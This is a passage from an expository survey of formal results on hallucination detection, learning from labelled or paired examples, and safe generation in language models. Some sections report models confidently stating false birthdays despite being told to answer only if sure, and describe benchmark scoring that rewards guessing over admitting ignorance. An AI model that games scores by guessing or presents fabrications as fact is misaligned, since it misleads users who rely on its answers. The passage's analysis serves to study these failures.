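The paper's subtitle, "Sparse Hallucination Beats Mode Collapse", is accurate under this measure. However, by the argument with N and the Pₘ, any learner that covers a positive share of N on time must keep making errors forever on some sparser target Pₘ.

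## Detecting invalid outputs, and what labelled errors add

We could leave the generator unchanged and have a separate checker decide whether its outputs stay inside K. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) defines a game for such a checker and works out when the checker can succeed.

### The detection game

The adversary picks a target language K from the collection, an enumeration of K, and a set G of strings. G stands for everything a language model can output. It may be any set of strings, and it need not be on the list of candidates. In each round:

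1. The adversary reveals a string of K.
2. The checker asks finitely many questions of the form "is w in G?" and gets correct answers.
3. The checker outputs "valid" if it judges that G lies inside K, and "invalid" if not.

The checker also has a membership oracle for the candidates, but it gets no feedback on its verdicts. It succeeds if, from some round on, every verdict is correct. A collection allows detection if a single checker succeeds for every K, every enumeration and every G.

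The checker judges G as a whole, so "invalid" is the right answer if even one string in G is outside K. Judging a single string w would be trivial in the limit. The checker could call w invalid until the adversary reveals it, which must happen eventually if w is in K. The same rule works for any finite G. But if G is infinite, the adversary can always hold back some of G's strings, so the rule may reject a valid generator forever.

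### Detection from correct examples is as hard as identification

Karbasi and colleagues prove that a countable collection allows detection exactly when a learner can identify it in the limit.

Suppose first that some learner identifies the collection. In round t, the checker takes the learner's current guess L and goes through the first t strings of the universe. If one of them is in G but not in L, the verdict is "invalid", and otherwise it is "valid". Eventually the learner settles on K. After that, every verdict is "valid" if G lies inside K. If G contains a string outside K, every verdict is "invalid" once t has also reached that string's position.

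For example, suppose the candidates are the sets of multiples of n, one for each positive integer n, and K is the set of even numbers. The learner guesses that K is the set of multiples of the greatest common divisor of its examples. The table shows the verdicts on two generators, one that outputs the multiples of 4, which are all valid, and one that outputs the multiples of 3, some of which are odd and therefore invalid.

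| Round | Adversary reveals | Guess for K | Verdict if G = multiples of 4 | Verdict if G = multiples of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | multiples of 12 | valid | valid (wrong) |
| 2 | 24 | multiples of 12 | valid | valid (wrong) |
| 3 | 36 | multiples of 12 | valid | invalid |
| 4 | 48 | multiples of 12 | invalid (wrong) | invalid |
| 5 | 8 | multiples of 4 | valid | invalid |
| 6 | 10 | multiples of 2 | valid | invalid |

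Karbasi and colleagues use the same collection as their introductory example and mistakenly state that no checker can succeed on it. The number n is a tell-tale for the multiples of n, since any candidate that contains n also contains all its multiples. Their theorem is unaffected, and it implies that detection is possible for this collection.

For the converse, suppose some checker succeeds on the collection. To identify K, a learner runs a copy of the checker on each of the first t languages, treating that language as G and using the membership oracle to answer the checker's queries. The learner outputs the first language that is consistent with the examples and that the checker currently classifies as valid.

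Consider a language that comes before K on the list and differs from it. If it lacks a string of K, the examples eventually rule it out. If it properly contains K, it has a string outside K, so the checker eventually calls it invalid in every round. K itself stays consistent, and the checker eventually calls it valid in every round. Only finitely many languages come before K, so there is a round after which the learner always names K. (The flawed proof of Theorem 5.1 on safe generation needed a similar round, but it re-sorted the list, so infinitely many languages could get ahead of K.)

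This proof runs the checker only on candidate languages, so detection is just as hard even if we know that G is one of them.

A checker fails on the collection consisting of N and the languages Eₘ. Let G be N, so that every question about G gets the answer "yes" and the checker learns nothing by asking. The adversary reveals strings of E₁ until the checker outputs "invalid", then does the same with E₃, and so on. If the checker never outputs "invalid" in some stage, the adversary stays there, and the checker has approved a generator with infinitely many invalid strings. If every stage ends, K is N, and the checker has rejected a valid generator infinitely often.

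Yet a learner can generate from this collection without error by outputting unseen even numbers, which belong to every candidate. A checker cannot restrict itself to such strings, because it has to judge whatever G contains.

Some collections do allow detection from correct examples alone. Kalavasis and colleagues mention that every finite collection is identifiable, for instance.

### Why labeled errors help

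In a second version of the game, the examples come from Gold's informant, which labels every string in the universe 1 (in K) or 0 (not in K). Karbasi and colleagues prove that a checker can then succeed on every countable collection.

The checker outputs "invalid" if any string labeled 0 so far is in G, and "valid" otherwise. If G lies inside K, no string of G ever gets label 0, so the checker is correct from the first round. If G contains a string outside K, the adversary must eventually label that string 0, and the checker outputs "invalid" from then on.

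This checker doesn't use the list of candidates or the strings labeled 1, so it also works for uncountable collections. These include the collection of all infinite sets of positive integers, on which an adversary can make every output of a generator wrong. The checker's verdict can change only once, from "valid" to "invalid", because it returns "invalid" only after finding a specific invalid string. A "valid" verdict means only that the checker has found no error yet, and the adversary can delay the evidence arbitrarily long.

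Labels break the growing-language argument because the checker can wait for evidence before it outputs "invalid". With only correct examples, a checker facing G = N had to output "invalid" at some point if K was E₁, even though no example could rule out K = N. The adversary exploited that guess by switching to E₃. With labels, the checker outputs "valid" until the adversary gives some number the label 0. If K is E₁, the adversary must eventually label 3, and once it has given 3 the label 0, it can no longer switch to E₃ or N.

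Whether labelled errors help depends on which errors get labels. Suppose the universe is all the integers, the candidates are again N and the Eₘ, and the adversary has to label only the negative integers as errors. The checker then sees infinitely many labelled errors, but every candidate already excludes the negative integers, so the labels don't help distinguish between candidates and detection remains impossible.

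### Labels in the two-language model

An informant gives each string one permanent label. In the model of Anastasopoulos and colleagues, a string with label 1 may later get label 0 as well, and a string in neither K nor H gets no label. Could a checker use those labels to decide whether G lies inside the safe language K∖H?

If the checker knows K, it can always succeed. It outputs "invalid" if it finds a string of G that is outside K or has label 0. A later label 0 causes no problem, because the checker never treats label 1 as proof that a string is safe. It succeeds even on the lists with K = Z and the growing harmful languages H₀, H₁, H₂, …, for which safe identification is impossible.

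Detection does not imply identification here because no string is ever confirmed as safe. The earlier proof that a checker yields an identifier used examples to rule out languages that are too small. A learner that names only the positive odd numbers passes every safety check but may leave out infinitely many safe strings.

If the checker does not know K, the unlabelled strings become a problem. In the earlier example, where K is N or some Eₘ and H is the set of negative integers, the 0 labels give no information about K, so judging G = N again means detecting invalid outputs from correct examples only.

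### Pairs with one hidden error

*Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* considers a weaker signal. In each round the adversary reveals an unordered pair of strings, exactly one of which is in K, without indicating which. Every string of K must appear in some pair, but strings outside K need not. Li and colleagues have in mind data in which people report only that two items belong in different groups, perhaps because individual labels are costly or sensitive.

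Learning can be impossible when the pairs don't show which member is valid. Suppose K is either the odd or the even positive integers. A single valid example would identify K, but the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} and so on fit both targets. No learner can identify K from these pairs. No learner can generate from K either, because its outputs would eventually have to be both odd and even. A checker also fails if G is the set of odd numbers, because it would have to answer "valid" for one target and "invalid" for the other after seeing the same pairs.

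In other cases the pairs are very informative. If the universe is N and the candidates are the languages N∖{i}, every pair must contain the missing number i. After the pair {3, 1}, i must be 1 or 3, so the learner can safely output 4. After a second pair, {3, 2}, i must be 3.

Li and colleagues give an exact condition for identification, assuming that the collection is countable and that no candidate is empty or the whole universe. The collection must satisfy Angluin's condition. Also, if neither of two candidates contains the other, the two must share at least one string and together cover the universe.

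Two such candidates, A and B, show where the second requirement comes from. The adversary can pair strings that are only in A with strings that are only in B, and each of these pairs fits both targets. It can also pair a string that A and B share with a string outside both, if one exists. If A and B together cover the universe, there is no such string. When K is A, the shared string's partner must then lie outside A and therefore in B, so both strings in the pair are in B, which rules B out.

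So, under the same assumption, a learner can identify a collection from pairs only if it could also do so from correct examples. The same is true of detection, even though every pair contains an error, because the proof that a checker yields an identifier carries over. The checker eventually rejects any candidate with a string outside K. A candidate properly inside K lacks some string x of K, and the pair containing x rules it out because neither string in the pair is in the candidate. If the candidates are N and the Eₘ in the universe of all integers, for instance, the adversary can pair every number in K with −1 whichever candidate K is, so the errors don't help distinguish the candidates.

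Generation from pairs can also fail on a countable collection even when it succeeds on every finite part of that collection, as Li and colleagues show by constructing an example. But generation from pairs is possible for some collections that no learner can identify even from correct examples. One such collection consists of N and the languages N∖{i}, in the universe of all integers, where a learner can generate by outputting larger and larger numbers.

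Pairs have an advantage when some of the data are false. If the candidates are the languages N∖{i} and one example may be wrong, the adversary can reveal every number in N, which fits every candidate. With pairs, the learner can guess that i is the number missing from the fewest pairs. Suppose it sees {3, 1}, {3, 2}, {1, 4}, {3, 5}, {3, 4} and {3, 6}, where {1, 4} is false. The number 3 is missing from one pair and every other number from at least four, so the learner guesses N∖{3}. This rule works with any finite number of false pairs, even if the learner doesn't know how many there are.

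This tolerance ends if the number of false pairs can grow without limit, however slowly. The adversary can then repeat one pair that fits two targets in almost every round, and present the remaining pairs for both targets so rarely that the false ones never exceed the allowed number. Li and colleagues show that this makes any two candidates indistinguishable.

### What follows for human feedback

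Karbasi and colleagues present their results as theoretical support for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of a model's outputs guide its further training. The theorems support part of this claim. If a collection lacks tell-tales, no amount of correct text is enough for a checker, but labeled errors can supply the missing information.

But they overstate their result when they call negative examples "fundamentally necessary" for detection, since their own theorem makes an exception for identifiable collections. The theorems are also about checkers, whereas this kind of training changes a generator. And people often judge outputs by comparing two of them. A preference for one answer does not show whether either is false, so it is neither the kind of label the positive theorem requires nor a contrastive pair.

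The positive theorem also needs correct labels. Suppose the universe is N, the candidates are N and N∖{1}, and G is N. If the adversary may give one wrong label, it can label every number as valid under both targets, so no checker can be right in both cases. Repeated labels would solve this problem if every string got infinitely many labels and only finitely many labels were ever wrong, because the checker could go by the majority for each string.

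Karbasi and colleagues leave open the question of noisy labels, which matters in practice. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) points out that human-verified labels are expensive and that the amount of noise in detectors' training data is often unknown. It cites an experiment by Zhu and colleagues in which BERT, an older language model, performed well despite random label errors but poorly when the errors depended on the text being labeled. Human errors may well depend on the text, if raters tend to miss the same convincing falsehoods.

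The theorem also doesn't limit how many labels a checker needs. Let K be the multiples of 4, and let G be the same set plus the number 2. The adversary can label a million other errors before it labels 2, and none of them helps. A checker could avoid these unhelpful labels if it chose which strings to have labelled. *Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback* proves that a learner can identify every countable collection if it may ask in each round whether a string of its choice is in K. A checker with this power can go through the strings of G in order, asking about each one, and output "invalid" after the first "no". But it may still have to ask about a million valid strings before it reaches an invalid one.

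A useful bound would require a weaker goal. Karbasi and colleagues suggest asking only whether the density of hallucinations exceeds some threshold. If outputs were independent random samples and 1% of them were invalid, 300 correctly labeled outputs would include at least one error with a probability of about 95%. This calculation isn't possible in the detection game, because G is a set without frequencies and a generator counts as invalid if it has even one invalid string.

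## What the theorems imply about hallucination in real language models

A real language model usually gives every possible string a probability above zero. As Kalai and Vempala point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), such a model must hallucinate with some positive probability. The correct verdict on it in the detection game is therefore always "invalid", but users care about how often the errors occur.

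### From the game to a chatbot

In the game, the learner chooses what to write about, so if each string is a question paired with its answer, it can succeed by printing one correct sum after another. A chatbot has to answer or decline whatever questions its users ask. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) account for this by drawing prompts from a fixed distribution and measuring the errors among the responses.

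Developers also stop training after a finite number of examples and release the resulting model. Even with a guarantee of generation in the limit, every string that model produces could be invalid.

But the theorems don't predict lasting errors either. The languages that computer programs can recognize form a countable collection, and Panigrahi and colleagues needed an uncountable collection to force an error rate above zero. The game therefore doesn't explain why real models still hallucinate after long training.

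Validity in the game differs from truth. The adversary shows only strings of K, whereas real training text contains falsehoods, and a model that imitates this text perfectly will sometimes repeat them. Kalavasis and colleagues do not count a falsehood copied from the training data as a hallucination, but it still misleads the user. A true answer can also be harmful. Working instructions for making a poison are true, but whether it is safe to give them may depend on facts about the user that the prompt doesn't reveal.

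### Random examples instead of an adversary

Because nobody arranges training text to mislead a particular learner, Kalavasis and colleagues also study a version in which the examples are drawn independently from a distribution that gives positive probability to exactly the strings in K. They define the generation error after n examples as the probability that the trained generator can output a string outside K or one from its training data.

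For every countable collection, there is a learner whose generation error falls exponentially as the number of random examples grows. The learner described earlier made a million errors because the adversary showed it only multiples of 6 when the target was the multiples of 3. A single odd example would have ruled out the multiples of 2 and stopped the errors. If the examples are instead drawn at random and each has a one-half chance of being odd, the chance that 20 examples are all even is about one in a million.

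The speed depends on the distribution, which the user doesn't know. If only one example in a million is odd, there is a 37% chance that the learner has seen none even after a million examples.

Drawing examples at random doesn't remove the conflict between validity and coverage. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that if a collection is not identifiable in the limit, no generator can achieve exact breadth with an error that tends to zero. They again assume that a program can decide which strings the generator can output. This assumption holds for every generator that writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, even if it uses other software to do so.

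The collection of N and the languages Eₘ shows why randomness doesn't help. Suppose some learner achieves exact breadth with a probability that tends to 1, whatever the target and the distribution. If the examples come from a distribution on E₁, then after enough of them, say 1,000, the learner's output set is the unseen part of E₁ with a probability of at least 90%. Giving the number 3 a probability of one in a million, and scaling the other probabilities down slightly, changes the target to E₃. But 1,000 examples include a 3 only about 0.1% of the time, so after 1,000 examples the learner almost always behaves as it would if the target were E₁.

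Given enough examples, the learner must cover E₃. The adversary then adds the number 5 with a far smaller probability, and continues in this way until every positive integer has a positive probability, so the target is N. Although the adversary no longer controls the order of the examples, it can make the added numbers so rare that, at infinitely many sample sizes, the learner has at least an 80% chance of leaving out infinitely many valid strings.

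### How many examples a guarantee needs

Arenas, Barceló and colleagues study how many distinct examples guarantee valid output when the list of candidate languages is finite, in *Language Generation in the Limit: Complexity Barriers and Implications for Learning* (2026). A finite number of examples is always enough, but that number can be enormous even for two simple languages.

One of their examples uses an alphabet of 20 numbered symbols. In the first language, each odd-numbered symbol appears at most once and each even-numbered symbol at least once. The second language swaps these rules. The two languages share only the strings that contain every symbol exactly once, of which there are 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. An adversary can show the learner all of these strings before giving any information about which language is the target.

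These languages are locally threshold testable, meaning that their rules concern how a string begins and ends and how often certain short pieces occur in it. The number of examples needed grows exponentially with the size of the descriptions for this class, and can grow doubly exponentially for regular languages. For five languages over two symbols, each recognized by a ten-state machine, the general upper bound is 2 to the power 100,000. Arenas and colleagues construct families of languages that come close to bounds of this kind.

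For context-free languages, no program can take two grammars and calculate how many examples would be enough. Given any computer program, Arenas and colleagues construct two grammars whose languages share exactly 2ᵗ strings if the program halts after t steps. A sufficient number of examples would therefore give an upper bound on how long the program could run before halting, and computing that bound would solve the halting problem.

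These numbers assume the least helpful examples. With 20 symbols, a single string with a repeated symbol reveals the target, and random text might well include one early on. The results rule out a practical guarantee that rests only on knowing which kind of grammar generated the text, but they don't show that a real model needs 10¹⁸ examples to write grammatical sentences.

### Why a well-fitted model makes errors

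A different line of work studies how often a model with limited data will be wrong. Kalai and Vempala's 2023 result concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Some true statements never occur in the training data, and the missing mass is the probability that the next statement from the same source is one of these. A calibrated model, roughly one whose probabilities match how often things occur, gives about that much probability to statements it hasn't seen. If nearly all plausible unseen statements are false and the data don't favor the true ones, nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. The hallucination rate of a calibrated model is then roughly equal to the missing mass, as *Innovation* (2026) summarizes the result.

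Kalai and colleagues generalized this in September 2025 by comparing a generator with a judge. Suppose there are v plausible valid strings and w plausible wrong ones, and the training distribution contains only valid strings. The judge accepts a string if the model gives it a probability above 1/w. Its test consists half of strings from the training distribution and half of wrong strings picked uniformly at random. If j is the judge's error rate and err is the probability that the model generates a wrong string, then

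err ≥ 2j − v/w − δ.

Here δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted strings and the total the training distribution gives them.

The proof starts by splitting 2j into two parts. Since each kind of string makes up half of the test, 2j is the fraction of wrong strings that the judge accepts plus the share of the training distribution that it rejects. The model gives every accepted wrong string a probability above 1/w, so the accepted fraction is at most the model's total probability for those strings. The rejected share is at most the model's total probability for rejected strings plus δ. Valid strings contribute at most v/w to that total, because there are at most v of them with at most 1/w each, and wrong strings contribute the rest. The model's probabilities for accepted and rejected wrong strings add up to err, so 2j ≤ err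 + v/w + δ.

Suppose the training distribution contains the birthdays of 100 people, each equally often. With 365 possible dates, there are 100 valid statements and 36,400 wrong ones. A model has learned 80 of the birthdays, which it states correctly, and has no information about the other 20. In each version of the model below, the judge rejects the 20 true statements that the model hasn't learned and accepts few or no wrong ones, so j is about 10%.

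| What the model does with the remaining 20% of its probability | δ | Lower bound on err | Actual err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads it evenly over all dates for the 20 people | 0 | 19.7% | 19.9% |
| States one wrong date for each of them | 20% | none | 20% |
| Repeats the 80 birthdays it knows | 20% | none | 0 |
| Outputs "I don't know" | 20% | none | 0 |

The inequality forces errors only in the first row. A miscalibrated model may avoid errors, as in the last two rows, or be confidently wrong, as in the second.

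Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual training objective pushes a model toward the first row. In pretraining, developers fit a model to a large body of text by rewarding it for giving that text high probability. If δ isn't zero, scaling the probabilities of all accepted strings up or down by a common factor would improve the fit, so a model trained to a local optimum should have a small δ. The last two models in the table would fit very badly, because they give zero probability to 20% of the statements in the training distribution.

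For a pretrained model, generating valid strings is at least as hard as judging validity, because the model has to match the frequencies of its examples. A learner in the limit can keep to a small part of the target language, however poorly this matches those frequencies. Detecting invalid strings can therefore be harder for it than generating valid ones, as the earlier finding showed.

### What a 20% singleton rate implies

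Kalai and colleagues estimate the missing mass with the singleton rate, which is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples, N. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, they expect a pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. A large share of facts seen only once is a sign that many others never appeared at all, so the hallucinations need not be about the facts the model saw once.

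The 20% figure leaves out correction terms. If a question has 364 wrong answers and the model is perfectly calibrated, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 7.7% when N is a million and 18.0% when N is 100 million, each with a probability of at least 99%. Kalai and colleagues also give an algorithm that produces a calibrated model whose error rate exceeds the singleton rate by at most 13/√N.

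Missing facts aren't the only source of errors. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes two tests of the model DeepSeek-V3. In May 2025, asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, the model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials, although the word itself contains the answer. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, spells out the word and counts correctly. Newer models have since replaced both, and these small demonstrations don't give an error rate for any model today.

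### Tests that reward guessing

The lower bound applies to pretrained models, which developers then train further, partly to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining errors largely to how the field scores models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. If a test asks once for each of the 100 people's birthdays, a model that abstains on the 20 it doesn't know scores 80, and one that guesses scores 80.05 on average.

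Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but an admission of ignorance may still score lower there than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

They propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. For a model that is right with probability p, the expected score from answering is then p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper gives 2, which doesn't fit its formula). The abstaining model still scores 80, but the guessing model now averages about 20. As t approaches 1, the penalty grows without limit and a model should answer only when it is certain, which is the rule the never-wrong learner follows.

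The calculation proves that guessing raises a model's expected score under the usual scoring, but it doesn't show how much of the hallucination in real models comes from this incentive. Measuring that would take an experiment in which developers trained otherwise identical models under the two scoring rules.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) claims that no one can eliminate hallucination from any language model. In its setup, a function f gives the one correct answer to every possible question, and a model hallucinates if its answer to at least one question differs from f's, however long it has been trained.

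In their proof, they number all the questions s₀, s₁, s₂, … and all the models under consideration h₀, h₁, h₂, …, counting each stage of training as a separate model. They then define f so that the correct answer to sᵢ differs from the answers of h₀, h₁, …, hᵢ. This makes h₀ wrong on every question, h₁ wrong on every question from s₁ on, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong on infinitely many questions, whatever its design or training data.

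The proof constructs f from the models' answers, so if h₀ answers "11" to "3 + 8", f must assign a different answer. Although Xu and colleagues argue that their formal world is part of the real one, the theorem shows only that each model fails for some f, which may not be the f that describes actual facts. Kalai and colleagues give the counterexample of a program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know".

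Xu and colleagues allow for abstention. They write that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but a model that answers any unseen question will hallucinate in some formal world. For the calculator, that might be a world where 3 + 8 is not 11.

Some real questions do cause the problem the paper describes. No program can decide for every pair of statements in first-order logic whether one follows from the other, so a model that always answers yes or no must sometimes be wrong. The paper also acknowledges that the theorem doesn't cover a model that gets information about f from a source other than its training examples, such as a database.

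Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but dispute its practical importance. They prove that some training method can make the probability of a hallucination as small as desired, whatever the correct answers are and however the prompts are distributed. The method needs enough training examples, all correct and drawn from the same distribution as users' prompts.

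The method in their proof memorizes every prompt it sees with its answer and returns an empty string for any other prompt. Very long prompts are rare, and there are only finitely many short ones, so with enough data the method will have stored almost every prompt that a user enters. But there are more than 4 × 10²⁸ 20-character strings of letters and spaces. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that the method can need a huge amount of data and do not recommend it for actual use.

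Both theorems can be true because an infinite set of questions can have a tiny probability. If users ask question number i with probability 1/2ⁱ, for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, a model that answers the first twenty questions correctly and all later ones incorrectly will be wrong on average less than once in a million prompts.

The disagreement is about what to measure. Xu and colleagues ask whether any error remains, while Suzuki and colleagues ask how likely an error is. The likelihood of error is the better measure for ordinary use, although a model that errs on one prompt in a million would still make about 1,000 errors in a billion prompts. It is less suitable when someone is searching for prompts that make the model fail, because those prompts don't come from a fixed distribution.

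Neither theorem gives the error rate of a model trained on a realistic amount of data, which Kalai and colleagues try to estimate. Suzuki and colleagues set aside Kalai and Vempala's earlier result as a case where the training data and the real world have different distributions. That description is unfair because Kalai and Vempala's bound holds even under ideal conditions. The bound is also consistent with Suzuki and colleagues' own theorem, because the missing mass tends to zero as the data grow.

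### Two readings of the safe-generation theorems

A similar dispute could arise over what it means that safe generation is impossible in general. Anastasopoulos and colleagues present this result as evidence that generating safely is fundamentally harder than generating validly, but they see room for narrow definitions of safety and say they don't mean to invalidate experimental work.

No training method can guarantee, for every possible language and every possible kind of harm, that the model will eventually produce only safe strings. The proof using decoy lists applies even to learners with unlimited data and computing power.

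Real data don't come from an adversary, but random data alone don't solve the problem. Suppose that, on the decoy lists, the probability that a learner's output is safe tends to 1 whenever there are infinitely many safe strings, however the examples are distributed. If the languages are Kₘ and Hₘ, the learner must eventually output a multiple of 4 at least 90% of the time, because by then it has almost certainly seen all the odd numbers up to m. If we then increase m and give the strings that this adds to the two languages a tiny total probability, the learner will almost certainly have seen none of the new strings at the same sample size, so it will behave as before.

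If we repeat this with ever larger m and ever smaller probabilities, K becomes N and H becomes the set of even numbers. There are then infinitely many sample sizes at which the learner outputs a harmful multiple of 4 with probability at least 80%.

This argument also supports the more hopeful reading, because it depends on distributions tailored to the learner, in which each new piece of evidence is far rarer than the last. A developer faces one language, one set of harms and one body of data, and usually knows a good deal about all of them. The theorem doesn't rule out a very low rate of harmful outputs under those conditions, just as Xu and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule out a low rate of false ones.

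It also doesn't rule out narrower goals. The guarantee for targets with finitely many harmful strings holds only in the limit, but if a program can recognize the harmful strings, a developer can block them from the first output onward. To ban a particular word, for instance, the developer can check each output and withhold any that contains it. This works whatever K is and however the model was trained, but it doesn't stop the model from expressing the same content in other words.
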